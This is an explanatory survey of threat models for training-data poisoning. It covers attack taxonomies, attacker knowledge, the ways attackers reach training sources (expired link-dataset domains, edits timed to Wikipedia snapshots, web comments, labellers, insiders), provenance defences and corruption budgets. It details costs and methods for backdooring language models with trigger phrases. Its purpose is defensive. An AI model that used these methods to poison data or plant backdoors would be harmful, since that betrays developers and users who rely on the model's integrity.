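# Threat models for training-data poisoning: who controls the data and what the attacker is assumed to know

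## What training-data poisoning is and what a threat model has to state

Training-data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters the data a machine-learning model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker might add new items, edit existing ones or change their labels, and the added or changed data is called the poison. The first known case, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), was in 2006, when researchers poisoned a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Others have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models, mostly in the laboratory.

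How worrying a poisoning result is depends on what the researchers assumed about the attacker. An attacker who can rewrite half the training set can ruin almost any model, so demonstrating that attack teaches us little. Security engineers therefore write their assumptions down in a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, what they can change and what they know.

### Fitting a model to honest examples

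A simple example is a spam filter trained on e-mails labelled spam or not spam. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines training data as a finite sequence of such labelled points, which is the only input the learner receives. A filter that memorised the spam messages and blocked exact repeats would miss new ones, so a useful filter has to generalise. SpamBayes, the open-source filter that Huang, Joseph and colleagues attacked in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, turns the counts into a score for each word, and combines the scores of the words in a new message.

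Most learning methods follow the same pattern. From a family of candidate models, the learner picks the one that makes the least costly mistakes on the training examples, with a penalty for complexity. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write this as

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \Omega} \sum_{(x,y) \in X} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda \rho(f)$$

Here $X$ is the training set, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct label. $\Omega$ is the family of candidate models, $\ell$ the loss from predicting $f(x)$ when the answer is $y$, and $\rho$ the complexity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. The "learner" is the whole procedure that turns data into a model, including this minimisation, any filtering of the data beforehand, the settings and the random choices.

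The formula does not include future mail. Making few mistakes on old mail helps with new mail only if the two are alike, so the standard theory assumes that each training example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that the inputs the model receives in use come from that same distribution. The second part is called the stationarity assumption. Under it, the error on the training set is a usable estimate of the error in use, and more data improves the estimate. The theory also assumes, usually implicitly, that nobody chose the examples to influence the resulting model.

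Even without an attacker, training examples may not be drawn independently from a single distribution, since spam, for example, changes over time. An attacker deliberately breaks this assumption by adding poison from a distribution of their choice, so the examples no longer share one. If the attacker chooses the poison after looking at the clean data, or with one particular future input in mind, the poison is also not independent of that data or input.

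Losing the independence between the training data and the test example does surprising damage. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a coin. A learner sees a long record of tosses and must guess one further toss. The adversary sees both the record and the further toss, and may alter a small share of the record before the learner gets it. Suppose the coin lands heads 50.5% of the time, the record holds a million tosses, and the learner guesses whichever side came up more often. Heads will lead by about 10,000. An adversary who may alter 1% of the record can change 10,000 heads to tails, which is more than enough to put tails ahead. The adversary does this when the further toss is heads, so the learner guesses tails, and leaves the record alone when it is tails, so the learner guesses heads. The learner is therefore wrong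 almost every time, compared with 49.5% of the time on unaltered data. A longer record would not help, because the number of tosses the adversary may alter grows in proportion.

A learner can do better by guessing partly at random, but only up to a point. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that even the best learner suffers an excess error (error beyond that of the best model in the family) of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the share of the data the adversary may alter and $d$ measures how flexible the family of models is. With $n$ honest examples and no poisoning, the excess error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an adversary who may alter 1% of the data can therefore, in the worst case, leave a learner with millions of examples with about the same excess error as one trained on a hundred honest examples. This result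 assumes that the adversary reads every clean example and knows exactly which case the learner will have to predict, which is true of few real attackers.

### Attacks on training and attacks on the finished model

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the vocabulary for sorting such attacks. Its main distinction is between causative attacks, which influence the training data, and exploratory attacks, which do not affect training but search for inputs that the existing model gets wrong. For example, a spammer who misspells a telltale word to get past a filter is making an exploratory attack. Training-data poisoning is the newer name for causative attacks.

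Two further axes describe the attacker's goal. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, while an availability attack causes so many errors, usually by blocking legitimate input, that people can no longer use the system. Either kind can be targeted at one or a few inputs, or indiscriminate. The same group pointed out that this second axis is a continuum, but combining its two ends with the two kinds of attack gives four causative cases, and the 2010 paper works through all of them for a spam filter.

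In a targeted integrity attack, for example, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless mail reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same words, so a filter that looks only at single words treats them alike, and once it has learned to accept the harmless mail it will accept the pitch. The filter has to retrain on the harmless mail before the campaign starts, which the spammer cannot guarantee. If the spammer has dozens of variants of the pitch and needs any one of them to get through, the attack is indiscriminate, and easier.

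Availability attacks instead make the filter block legitimate mail. A dishonest trader who wants a competitor to miss an order can send the competitor spam containing words likely to appear in the order. After the filter has trained on that spam, those words count as evidence of spam, and the genuine order goes to the junk folder. In the indiscriminate version, which Huang and colleagues call a dictionary attack, the attacker puts an entire lexicon into the messages. Most words rarely appear in anyone's mail, so a few attack messages outweigh the legitimate evidence about them, and a single message can contain thousands of words. When legitimate mail starts to disappear, the user turns off the filter, and the spammer's advertisements get through.

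Researchers have since added a category that the 2006 scheme lacked, the backdoor. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides poisoning into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so ordinary testing can easily miss it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted one in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random gibberish. Including 250 such documents in the training data made the models produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. This attack fits the 2006 scheme awkwardly because the gibberish is a denial of service, but only on prompts of the attacker's choosing, and NIST classifies backdoors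 as integrity attacks.

### The game between defender and attacker

A taxonomy sorts attacks by their effects. To work out whether an attack succeeds, one also needs to know who moves when. Huang and colleagues set this out as a game:

1. The defender chooses a learner.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures, one for corrupting the training data and one for corrupting the data the model will meet in use. The attacker may know which learner the defender chose.
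3. The learner receives a training set that includes the corruption and produces a model.
4. The model makes predictions on the test data, to which the attacker's second procedure may have added corruption of its own, and an evaluator compares each prediction with the true answer.

The order of moves favours the attacker, because defenders have to commit to a learner, and often publish it, before anyone attacks. Much of the poisoning literature doesn't use the second corruption procedure, but a backdoor needs it because somebody has to put the trigger into the input. In the 2010 version of the game, Barreno and colleagues also assign a cost to every prediction and assume, for simplicity, that whatever hurts the defender benefits the attacker. A targeted attack is then one where nearly all the cost is concentrated on a few inputs.

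A threat model has to state three things that the rules leave open. The first is the attacker's goal, or which errors in step 4 count as a win. The second is control over the data, which covers what the training-corruption procedure may do and how much of the data it may affect. The third is what the attacker knows when choosing that procedure. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues treated knowledge as one of the attacker's capabilities, but Cinà and colleagues and NIST both list it separately. Cinà and colleagues also add an item that earlier work had not made explicit, whether the attacker knows in advance the inputs that the model is supposed to get wrong, because they found that some attacks depend on it.

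Threat models can differ even when the attacker's goal is nearly the same. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), the attacker succeeds if the model gives one chosen input the label the attacker wants. This attacker can flip training labels but cannot change the inputs, and knows the family of models but not the loss function, the training procedure or the weights. The attacker in Chornomaz and colleagues' work also targets a single input, but can replace whole training examples after seeing all the clean data. A learner that withstands the first attacker might still fail against the second.

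Whether a poisoning attack is feasible can depend on a single assumption, such as who labels the data. Suppose an attacker wants to get one particular spam message past a filter by putting copies of it in the training set with the label "not spam". On a webmail service that learns from its users' clicks, this takes almost no skill, because the attacker can open some accounts, send them the message and mark it as legitimate. NIST describes targeted poisoning by an attacker who controls the labels in the same way, as inserting a few mislabelled samples. The attack is much harder against a filter that one person trains on their own mail, because the owner does the labelling, has no reason to sabotage the filter, and is hard to trick into calling spam legitimate. Huang and colleagues judged the attack unrealistic in that setting and dropped it. They built availability attacks instead, which work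 with correct labels, because a user will readily mark a strange message full of dictionary words as spam.

### How strong an attacker

When the facts about an attacker are unclear, the traditional advice is to overestimate the attacker rather than underestimate them. Barreno and colleagues followed this approach in 2010, assuming that the attacker knows the training algorithm and, in many cases, the training data too. A year later Huang and colleagues, several of them the same people, endorsed Kerckhoffs's principle that security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. But they warned that it may be "overly pessimistic" to assume an attacker knows everything, since such an attacker could rebuild the exact model and design the best possible attack on it.

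Recent papers make very different assumptions about what the attacker knows and can access. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture and the value of every parameter at every step of training. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for removing poison before training, assumes the attacker knows the exact architecture, the data sources and every detail of the filter. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues assume an attacker who posts comments on public web pages, has no access to the developer's code, data or weights, and does not know which pages the developer's crawler will collect.

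Assuming an all-knowing attacker is more suitable for evaluating a defence than an attack. A defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who knows less but has the same goal and access. Overestimating the attacker's knowledge is therefore safe, but Barreno and colleagues cautioned that hardening a learner against the worst case generally makes it less effective on average. An attack that works only with complete knowledge may never be a threat in practice. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) ran published attacks through standardised tests and found their success so sensitive to the details of the setup that they doubted existing methods would work in realistic conditions.

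## Finding out who can put data into the training set

Most poisoning research assumes an attacker who can already change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that hundreds of papers had studied what such an attacker could do, but researchers still poorly understood how the attacker would get the data in. That depends on the source, because different people control different parts of the training set. A language model's training set may combine a web crawl, an encyclopedia, answers labelled by contractors, ratings from users and text generated by another model. If a threat model grants the attacker 1% of the training data without specifying which sources the attacker controls, nobody can check whether it is realistic.

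### Five questions to ask of each source

To trace control over a source, follow one item from the person who created it to the training step that uses it, and write down everyone who could have changed it or influenced its selection. Five questions cover the route:

1. Who writes the content?
2. Who selects it? Someone who can write but not select has only a chance of getting poison in. The inclusion probability is the chance that an item an attacker plants at a source ends up in the final training set.
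3. Who labels it? Captions, rankings and ratings all count as labels here. An attacker who controls only the content has to work with whatever labels other people attach.
4. Who can change it after someone has checked it?
5. Who sets the training order? Models learn from one small batch of examples at a time, and Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, note that language models temporarily overfit to what they have just seen. When an item arrives can therefore matter too.

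The table gives typical answers to the first four questions.

| Source | Who writes it | Who selects it | Who labels it | Who can change it after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Site owners, and anyone whose comments they publish | The crawler's operator, then the developer's filters | Usually nobody | Staff who handle the stored copy |
| Dataset published as a list of links | Site owners | The dataset's maintainer | The maintainer, often by copying captions from the page | Whoever owns the web address at download time |
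| Encyclopedia | Any editor | Whoever takes the snapshot, then the developer | Usually nobody | Any editor, until the snapshot |
| Contractors' labels | The developer, users or other contractors | The developer | Contractors | Staff of the labelling platform and the developer |
| User feedback | Users and the model they are talking to | The developer | Users | The developer's staff |
| Text from another model | The model, which its prompts and its own training data influence | The developer | Often the same model | The developer's staff |

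On the fifth question, the developer's code normally sets the order of the data, usually by shuffling it. The main exception is a system that retrains as new data comes in, because users can then choose when their data arrives. Insiders have no separate row because an insider may hold any of these positions.

### Datasets published as lists of links

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, instead of the images, because distributing billions of images would be expensive and would raise copyright and privacy problems. Developers then download the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. The images may have changed by then, so any checks the maintainers made when they compiled the list may no longer apply.

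Carlini and colleagues call an attack on this gap split-view poisoning. The easiest way to do this is to buy expired domains. When the holder of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can register it and put any image at its addresses in the list. The buyer does not need to know when a developer will download the dataset, since every later download will include the poison. LAION-400M is a list of about 408 million image-caption pairs, and 0.71% of its images were on expired domains. The researchers ranked the domains for sale by price per image and found that about $60 a year would buy control over at least 0.01% of the dataset, or some 40,000 images.

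The buyer cannot edit the captions but can choose images whose captions already suit the attack. To test this, Carlini and colleagues searched LAION-400M for images that had the label they wanted in their captions and were on domains they could have bought for a total of $1,000. They replaced those images in a private copy of the dataset and trained an image-and-text model on it. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model give a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. In a second experiment, poisoning made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

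An old list is only worth attacking if people still download from it, so the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests for a year, without serving any images. They counted a download only when a visitor requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled in that dataset. They recorded at least 10 downloads a month of LAION-400M and 29 of an older dataset, CC3M. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one in CC3M, owned by a speculator showing adverts, and none in LAION-400M.

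The remedy is an integrity hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if even one byte of a file changes. The maintainer computes a hash of each image when compiling the list and publishes it next to the image's address. The downloading program discards any image that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning completely if the maintainer is honest and computed the hash before the attacker took over the address, and if users check it. Users often skip the check. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset verified them.

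Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data, because website owners often resize or re-encode their images. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 version of CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A developer who kept only exact matches would have lost the other 1.8 million, nearly all presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of the images, but attackers can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original. Signatures that cameras attach to photographs have the same drawback as exact hashes. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that cropping, resizing or filtering a photograph makes its original signature useless for checking the new version.

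After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, added hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes. So whether the $60 attacker belongs in a threat model for a link-based dataset depends on whether the developer turned on the check.

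### Edits timed to a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. However, developers generally train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which keep whatever was on each page when it was copied, even if an editor removes it a minute later. An attacker who can predict when a page will be copied can make the edit just beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

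In 2022 the moment was easy to predict. Snapshots of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several jobs running in parallel went through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at about the same speed every time. The predicted time for article $i$ was therefore

$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the new snapshot, which Wikimedia announced publicly, and the bracket is how long the previous snapshot took to reach the article. Most predictions were within about half an hour. An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, and one who edits too early gives volunteers time to revert. Carlini and colleagues combined the prediction errors with 18 months of data on how quickly editors revert changes, and estimated that with the best lead time at least 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. Of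 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, and in the worst case the figure was 25.3%.

The researchers did not edit Wikipedia, so these figures do not reflect limits on editing speed or bans on the attacker's accounts. Both would hinder an attacker trying to poison thousands of articles much more than one who targets a handful and can try again at every snapshot.

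Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Saving snapshots of articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a single malicious edit, given that volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Wikimedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimate that editors would catch 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. Neither defence works against an edit that human readers don't find objectionable.

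Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket on the foundation's public task tracker, records a decision to publish monthly instead of twice a month and to replace some of the old files with a new export that staff described as more stable. The new export draws on a table of current page versions that Wikimedia updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). The 6.5% estimate was for the old page-by-page process, so it does not apply to the new export. But the old system still produces a file of current articles, and an attacker could still try to time edits so that they appear in it.

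Big companies may not use the public snapshots at all. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others are customers of a commercial service that offers a fresh copy every hour and a live stream of edits, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026). An attacker has no public schedule showing when such a customer will take its copy. The feed also scores each revision by how likely editors are to revert it, and Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that cautious customers wait for the next revision. This should help against crude vandalism but will probably do less against a plausible falsehood. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* warns that such signals are context about edits, not judgements about accuracy.

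### Comments on crawled web pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset for language models. About 97% of the dataset's documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An attacker cannot buy or edit most of those pages, but many of them accept comments. Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who only posts comments with an automated browser, much as propaganda campaigns do on social media.

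They estimated the inclusion probability by multiplying the chances of getting through three stages:

$$P(\text{include}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The first number is the share of pages with comments in a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To get the second, the researchers replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with poison, mostly short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the software that developers use to extract plain text from a page, which kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. Next, they ran the remaining pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules on things like length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three. Pages with their original comments did only slightly better, at 7.2%, so the results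 depended mostly on the rest of the page. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the poison over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, survival did not significantly improve.

The result is an inclusion probability of about 0.13%. Souly and colleagues backdoored models with 250 documents. To get that many included, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Only 3.4% of those pages would have comments, and the attacker would skip the rest, so they would post about 6,500 comments. The attacker could find suitable pages in advance by searching Common Crawl's archive, as the researchers did.

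Several things could make the attack harder than this. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to try more than 800,000 to post the same number of comments. Moderators and spam filters would delete some of the comments, but the researchers could not measure how many because they tested posting only on their own private sites. The estimate also leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the attacker posts, because the sample consisted of pages that Common Crawl had already collected. Finally, the 0.13% figure is for the Dolma 3 filters, and other developers filter differently.

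The figure of 190,000 also combines experiments on different kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish, whereas the comments Graf and colleagues put through the filters were readable questions and answers. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would change a model's behaviour.

Graf and colleagues found that adverts sold through automated exchanges do not work as a way to get text into training data, even though anyone with money can place them on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts, and adverts load through scripts, so the researchers found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots. When they opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most adverts appeared, but about three quarters of the slots were in frames that a text extractor cannot read. Another 5.6% contained readable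 text, all of it either Google's own suggested links or stray code. The study did not cover sponsored articles, which site owners approve and publish themselves.

To test how comments in the training data affect a model, the researchers trained models of five sizes on text that included claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so 51 to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that rate, by its share of the training text. It gives results before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations, here without poison.

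| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

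Before tuning, larger models were no safer than smaller ones, and at the lowest dose they were more affected, possibly because they trained on more poison. Each model trained on about 40 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so 0.001% of the data was roughly 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is around 500 and 10,000 comments, respectively. At the survival rates above, getting 10,000 comments into the dataset would take over 250,000 posts, far more than 6,500.

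Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, an effect of two or three points remained regardless of the amount of poison, which may be noise because the test used only 20 new sentence pairs for each pair of companies. The results in the table are for poison laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Poison without the user and assistant labels worked almost as well before tuning, but had no effect on the largest model after tuning. Comments can evidently get into training data, but it is less clear that they can change the opinions of a finished chatbot, and the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than current commercial ones.

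### Labels, feedback and text from other models

Outsiders have less access to the data developers use in later training, but each item can have more effect because the datasets are smaller. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces how this data reaches the model.

Contractors who label data usually receive items that someone else has chosen, along with instructions that list the possible labels and a policy for settling disagreements. A dishonest contractor's power depends mainly on that policy. Suppose 5% of contractors are working together and the platform assigns items at random. If one person labels each item, the group controls 5% of the labels. If three people label each item and the majority wins, the group controls only the roughly 0.7% of items where it has at least two of the three labellers. The person who writes the instructions can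 influence every label without labelling anything, and so can whoever runs the software if the platform labels some items automatically.

Developers also record what users do with a deployed model and train on some of the records. These include explicit ratings and indirect signals, such as how heavily a user edits an answer or whether they abandon the conversation. The same person writes the prompt and supplies the label, as with the webmail filter that learns from its users' clicks. But the user does not write the answer, so an attacker has to get the model to produce the answer they want to reward. The developer decides which records to use, and a threat model should specify how much one person with many accounts could contribute.

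When developers train a model on text from another model, theirs inherits whatever the other model's trainers put into it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student depends on everyone who could influence the teacher, most of whom the developer cannot identify. If the teacher runs on another company's servers, that company can replace it without notice, and later batches of training text will come from a different model.

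Developers also use models to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite several hundred poisoned pages for each type of attack. Random gibberish survived on only 1.2% of the pages, so rewriting would hinder the 250-document attack. Harmful answers survived 70% of the time, but their trigger phrases survived only 6.7% of the time. Claims that one company is better than another survived 65.3% of the time. Rewriting therefore removes strange-looking text fairly well but mostly preserves ordinary false claims.

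### Insiders

Carlini and colleagues assumed that everyone who maintains, curates or downloads a dataset is honest. This was reasonable for a study of outsiders, but their defences therefore don't protect against a maintainer who adds poisoned entries to the list and computes correct hashes for them. They suggested publishing lists and hashes in a public log, so that a compromised maintainer could not quietly give one developer a different version from everyone else's.

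People inside a company can change the training set without editing any item in it. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a rule that decides which data goes to which part of the pipeline. Changing that rule changes the mix of data in the training set, even if the sources and the training code stay the same. Insiders can also change the training order, which outsiders rarely can.

An outsider can gain an insider's access by breaking into a company's systems. Early in 2026, attackers broke into the system that builds LiteLLM, a widely used AI software package, and published a version that stole users' passwords and keys. They weren't after training data, but build systems often hold credentials for model stores and computing clusters, so a similar break-in could let an outsider alter a dataset or a half-trained model. It is therefore better for a threat model to list positions and permissions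 than trusted employees.

### What provenance records can show

Data provenance is the record of where each training item came from and who could have altered it on the way. A developer with good records can look up the answers to most of the five questions. If poison turns up later, the developer can trace it to its source and remove everything else that came from there. Recent work has concentrated on making the records hard to forge.

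One common technique extends hashing from single files to whole datasets. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, a 2026 study of poisoned audio data, the system hashes each item's identifier, label and files, then hashes these hashes together in a tree until one value, the root, represents the entire dataset. Changing any label changes the root, so a trainer who recomputes it before starting will notice if someone has tampered with contractors' labels in storage. This does not help if a contractor chose the wrong label to begin with, because the root was computed from that label. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes signed and versioned dataset records, lists detecting data poisoning among their uses, but the method it describes detects tampering with data that someone has already signed, so it would miss a poisoned comment that was on the page when the crawler arrived.

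Records can also be incomplete. *Aegon* (2026) presents a system for logging AI companies' access to online content. The system makes changes to logged events detectable, but it cannot guarantee that a dishonest platform logged every event. The paper also calls it an open problem to prove that a company did not train on a given piece of content.

Liu and Sharma have partly solved this problem. Their software runs alongside training and records fingerprints of every batch of data, and of the model before and after each update, in a signed chain that nobody can edit without detection. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded data really produces the recorded change. Anyone with access to the model and its training data can check whether an item was used. The record covers every step in sequence, so it also establishes the training order. For a model with 2 billion parameters,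 training took at most 19% longer and used 11% more memory.

Liu and Sharma partly answer an objection from Cesarano and Monperrus, who argued that nobody can verify a training run by repeating it, because small hardware differences add up and two runs never give identical models. An attacker who controls the training cluster could therefore produce a poisoned model with valid paperwork. Liu and Sharma instead repeat single steps from recorded starting points, and they assume that the trainer may cheat. However, their fast version relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machines, and they have not tested it on models of commercial size.

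Even a flawless record would only show which data went into the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls proof of correct training "hollow without credible claims" about the data, but a credible claim about where a comment came from is not evidence that the comment is true or harmless. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) acknowledges that subtle backdoors may need separate tests, and that provenance depends on how many organisations adopt it. Low adoption is a particular problem for web data, because a company cannot require millions of strangers to sign their blog comments the way it can require its contractors to sign their labels.

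For such data, provenance is useful in practice for sorting items by who could have written them. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments before extracting a page's text, or filter them more strictly, and that they give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added user content as riskier. All of these steps would remove some honest writing along with the poison, and the researchers did not measure how much.

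## Setting a limit on how much the attacker can change

An attacker who can reach a source can rarely change everything in it. A threat model therefore needs a corruption budget, which is the most the attacker may change. The budget can be a share of the data, a number of items, or a size of change per item, and the choice can determine whether an attack looks feasible. If a developer collects ten times as much data, an attacker limited to 0.1% of it can plant ten times as many items, while an attacker limited to 250 documents can still plant only 250.

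### Inserting items and altering items

Huang and colleagues described two models of corruption. In the insertion model, the attacker controls a few items completely and the rest not at all. This suits a spammer, who can write any message but can send only so many. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the items, but only by a limited amount. If $x_i$ is an original item and $x_i'$ is what the learner receives, the two budgets are

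$$\#\{i : x_i' \neq x_i\} \le k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i \lVert x_i' - x_i \rVert \le r$$

where $k$ is a number of items and $r$ is the total size of the changes. An attacker in the insertion model may also add up to $k$ new items instead of replacing old ones.

One example of alteration is an attack on a detector that learned the normal traffic patterns of a backbone network and flagged anything unusual. The attacker sent extra traffic during training so that large swings would look normal when they later flooded a target. Each training item recorded the traffic on all 54 links during one time slice. The attacker could not add time slices, and could only partly control each one because it also contained everyone else's traffic. An attacker who saw only the traffic at their own entry point could raise average traffic by 10% and get 28% of later floods past the detector, compared with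 3.67% without poisoning.

When a system retrains regularly, the threat model needs to limit the number of retraining rounds as well as the change per round, because a cap on each round alone doesn't limit the total. The network's operators retrained the detector every week, after discarding traffic the previous version had flagged. An attacker who increased the extra traffic by 5% or 15% each week evaded the detector much more often within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% a week took longer but was harder to notice.

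Backdoor attacks on images often need both kinds of budget, because the attacker chooses how many images to poison and how visible to make the trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derived the trade-off between $\pi$, the share of one class that the attacker poisons, and $\alpha$, the strength of the trigger. The weakest trigger that works scales as $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$ for a model whose internal features stay fixed during training, and as $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$ for a network that learns its own features, as modern ones do. Poisoning 100 times fewer images therefore requires a trigger 10 times stronger in the first case, but only about 3.2 times stronger in the second. The proof covers a single artificial neuron and idealised data. In experiments on three standard image datasets, a weaker trigger was also enough against networks that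 learned features, at every poisoning rate. A threat model that limits only the share of poisoned images lets the attacker make up for a small share with a stronger trigger.

### Limits within each item

Attackers rarely control every part of the items they poison. Huang and colleagues noted that the sender of an e-mail chooses its words but cannot fully determine its route or arrival time, and cannot control the information mail servers add along the way. In the network example, the attacker could add traffic up to the capacity of each link but could not delay or remove other people's traffic.

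A threat model can also limit which class the attacker can change. Outsiders can usually create only malicious items, so a spammer can add spam to a victim's training set but cannot edit the victim's legitimate mail. Huang and colleagues assumed this throughout and left insiders who alter the benign class to future work.

It also matters whether the attacker can change labels. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on a backdoor attack against image classifiers, distinguishes dirty-label from clean-label attacks. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to some images and changes their labels to the class they want the model to predict. Anyone who looks at these images can see that the labels are wrong. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels. This is harder to spot but also harder to carry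 out, because the model can learn to predict the label from the rest of the image, with less reliance on the trigger.

A clean-label attacker who can only modify existing images of one class can poison at most that class's share of the dataset. With 1,000 classes of equal size, that share is 0.1%, so poisoning 1% of the data is impossible. With ten equal classes, 1% of the data is a tenth of the target class. Comparing two attacks at "1% poisoning" is therefore misleading unless both attackers have the same control over labels and the datasets have a similar number of classes.

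How much data an attacker could plausibly poison also depends on their position. Most backdoor studies assume 5% of the training data or less, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), because an outsider has to avoid alerting the developer. A malicious developer has no such constraint and could poison the entire training set. Anyone checking a model downloaded from a stranger should therefore test their defences at high poisoning rates as well as low ones.

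### Formal models of corruption

To prove anything about a corruption budget, researchers need an exact rule for how the corruption happens. Three rules are common, and "10% corruption" means something different under each.

The mildest is Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber. The attacker picks a poison distribution $Q$, and each training item comes from $Q$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and from the clean distribution $P$ otherwise. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write this as

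$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

The attacker does not react to the particular clean items that turn up.

Leslie Valiant introduced a stronger model in 1985, and Kearns and Li developed it in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a fixed probability that an adversary supplies it. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of clean data and the learner's current internal state. It also has unlimited computing power, but it can corrupt only a random selection of the examples.

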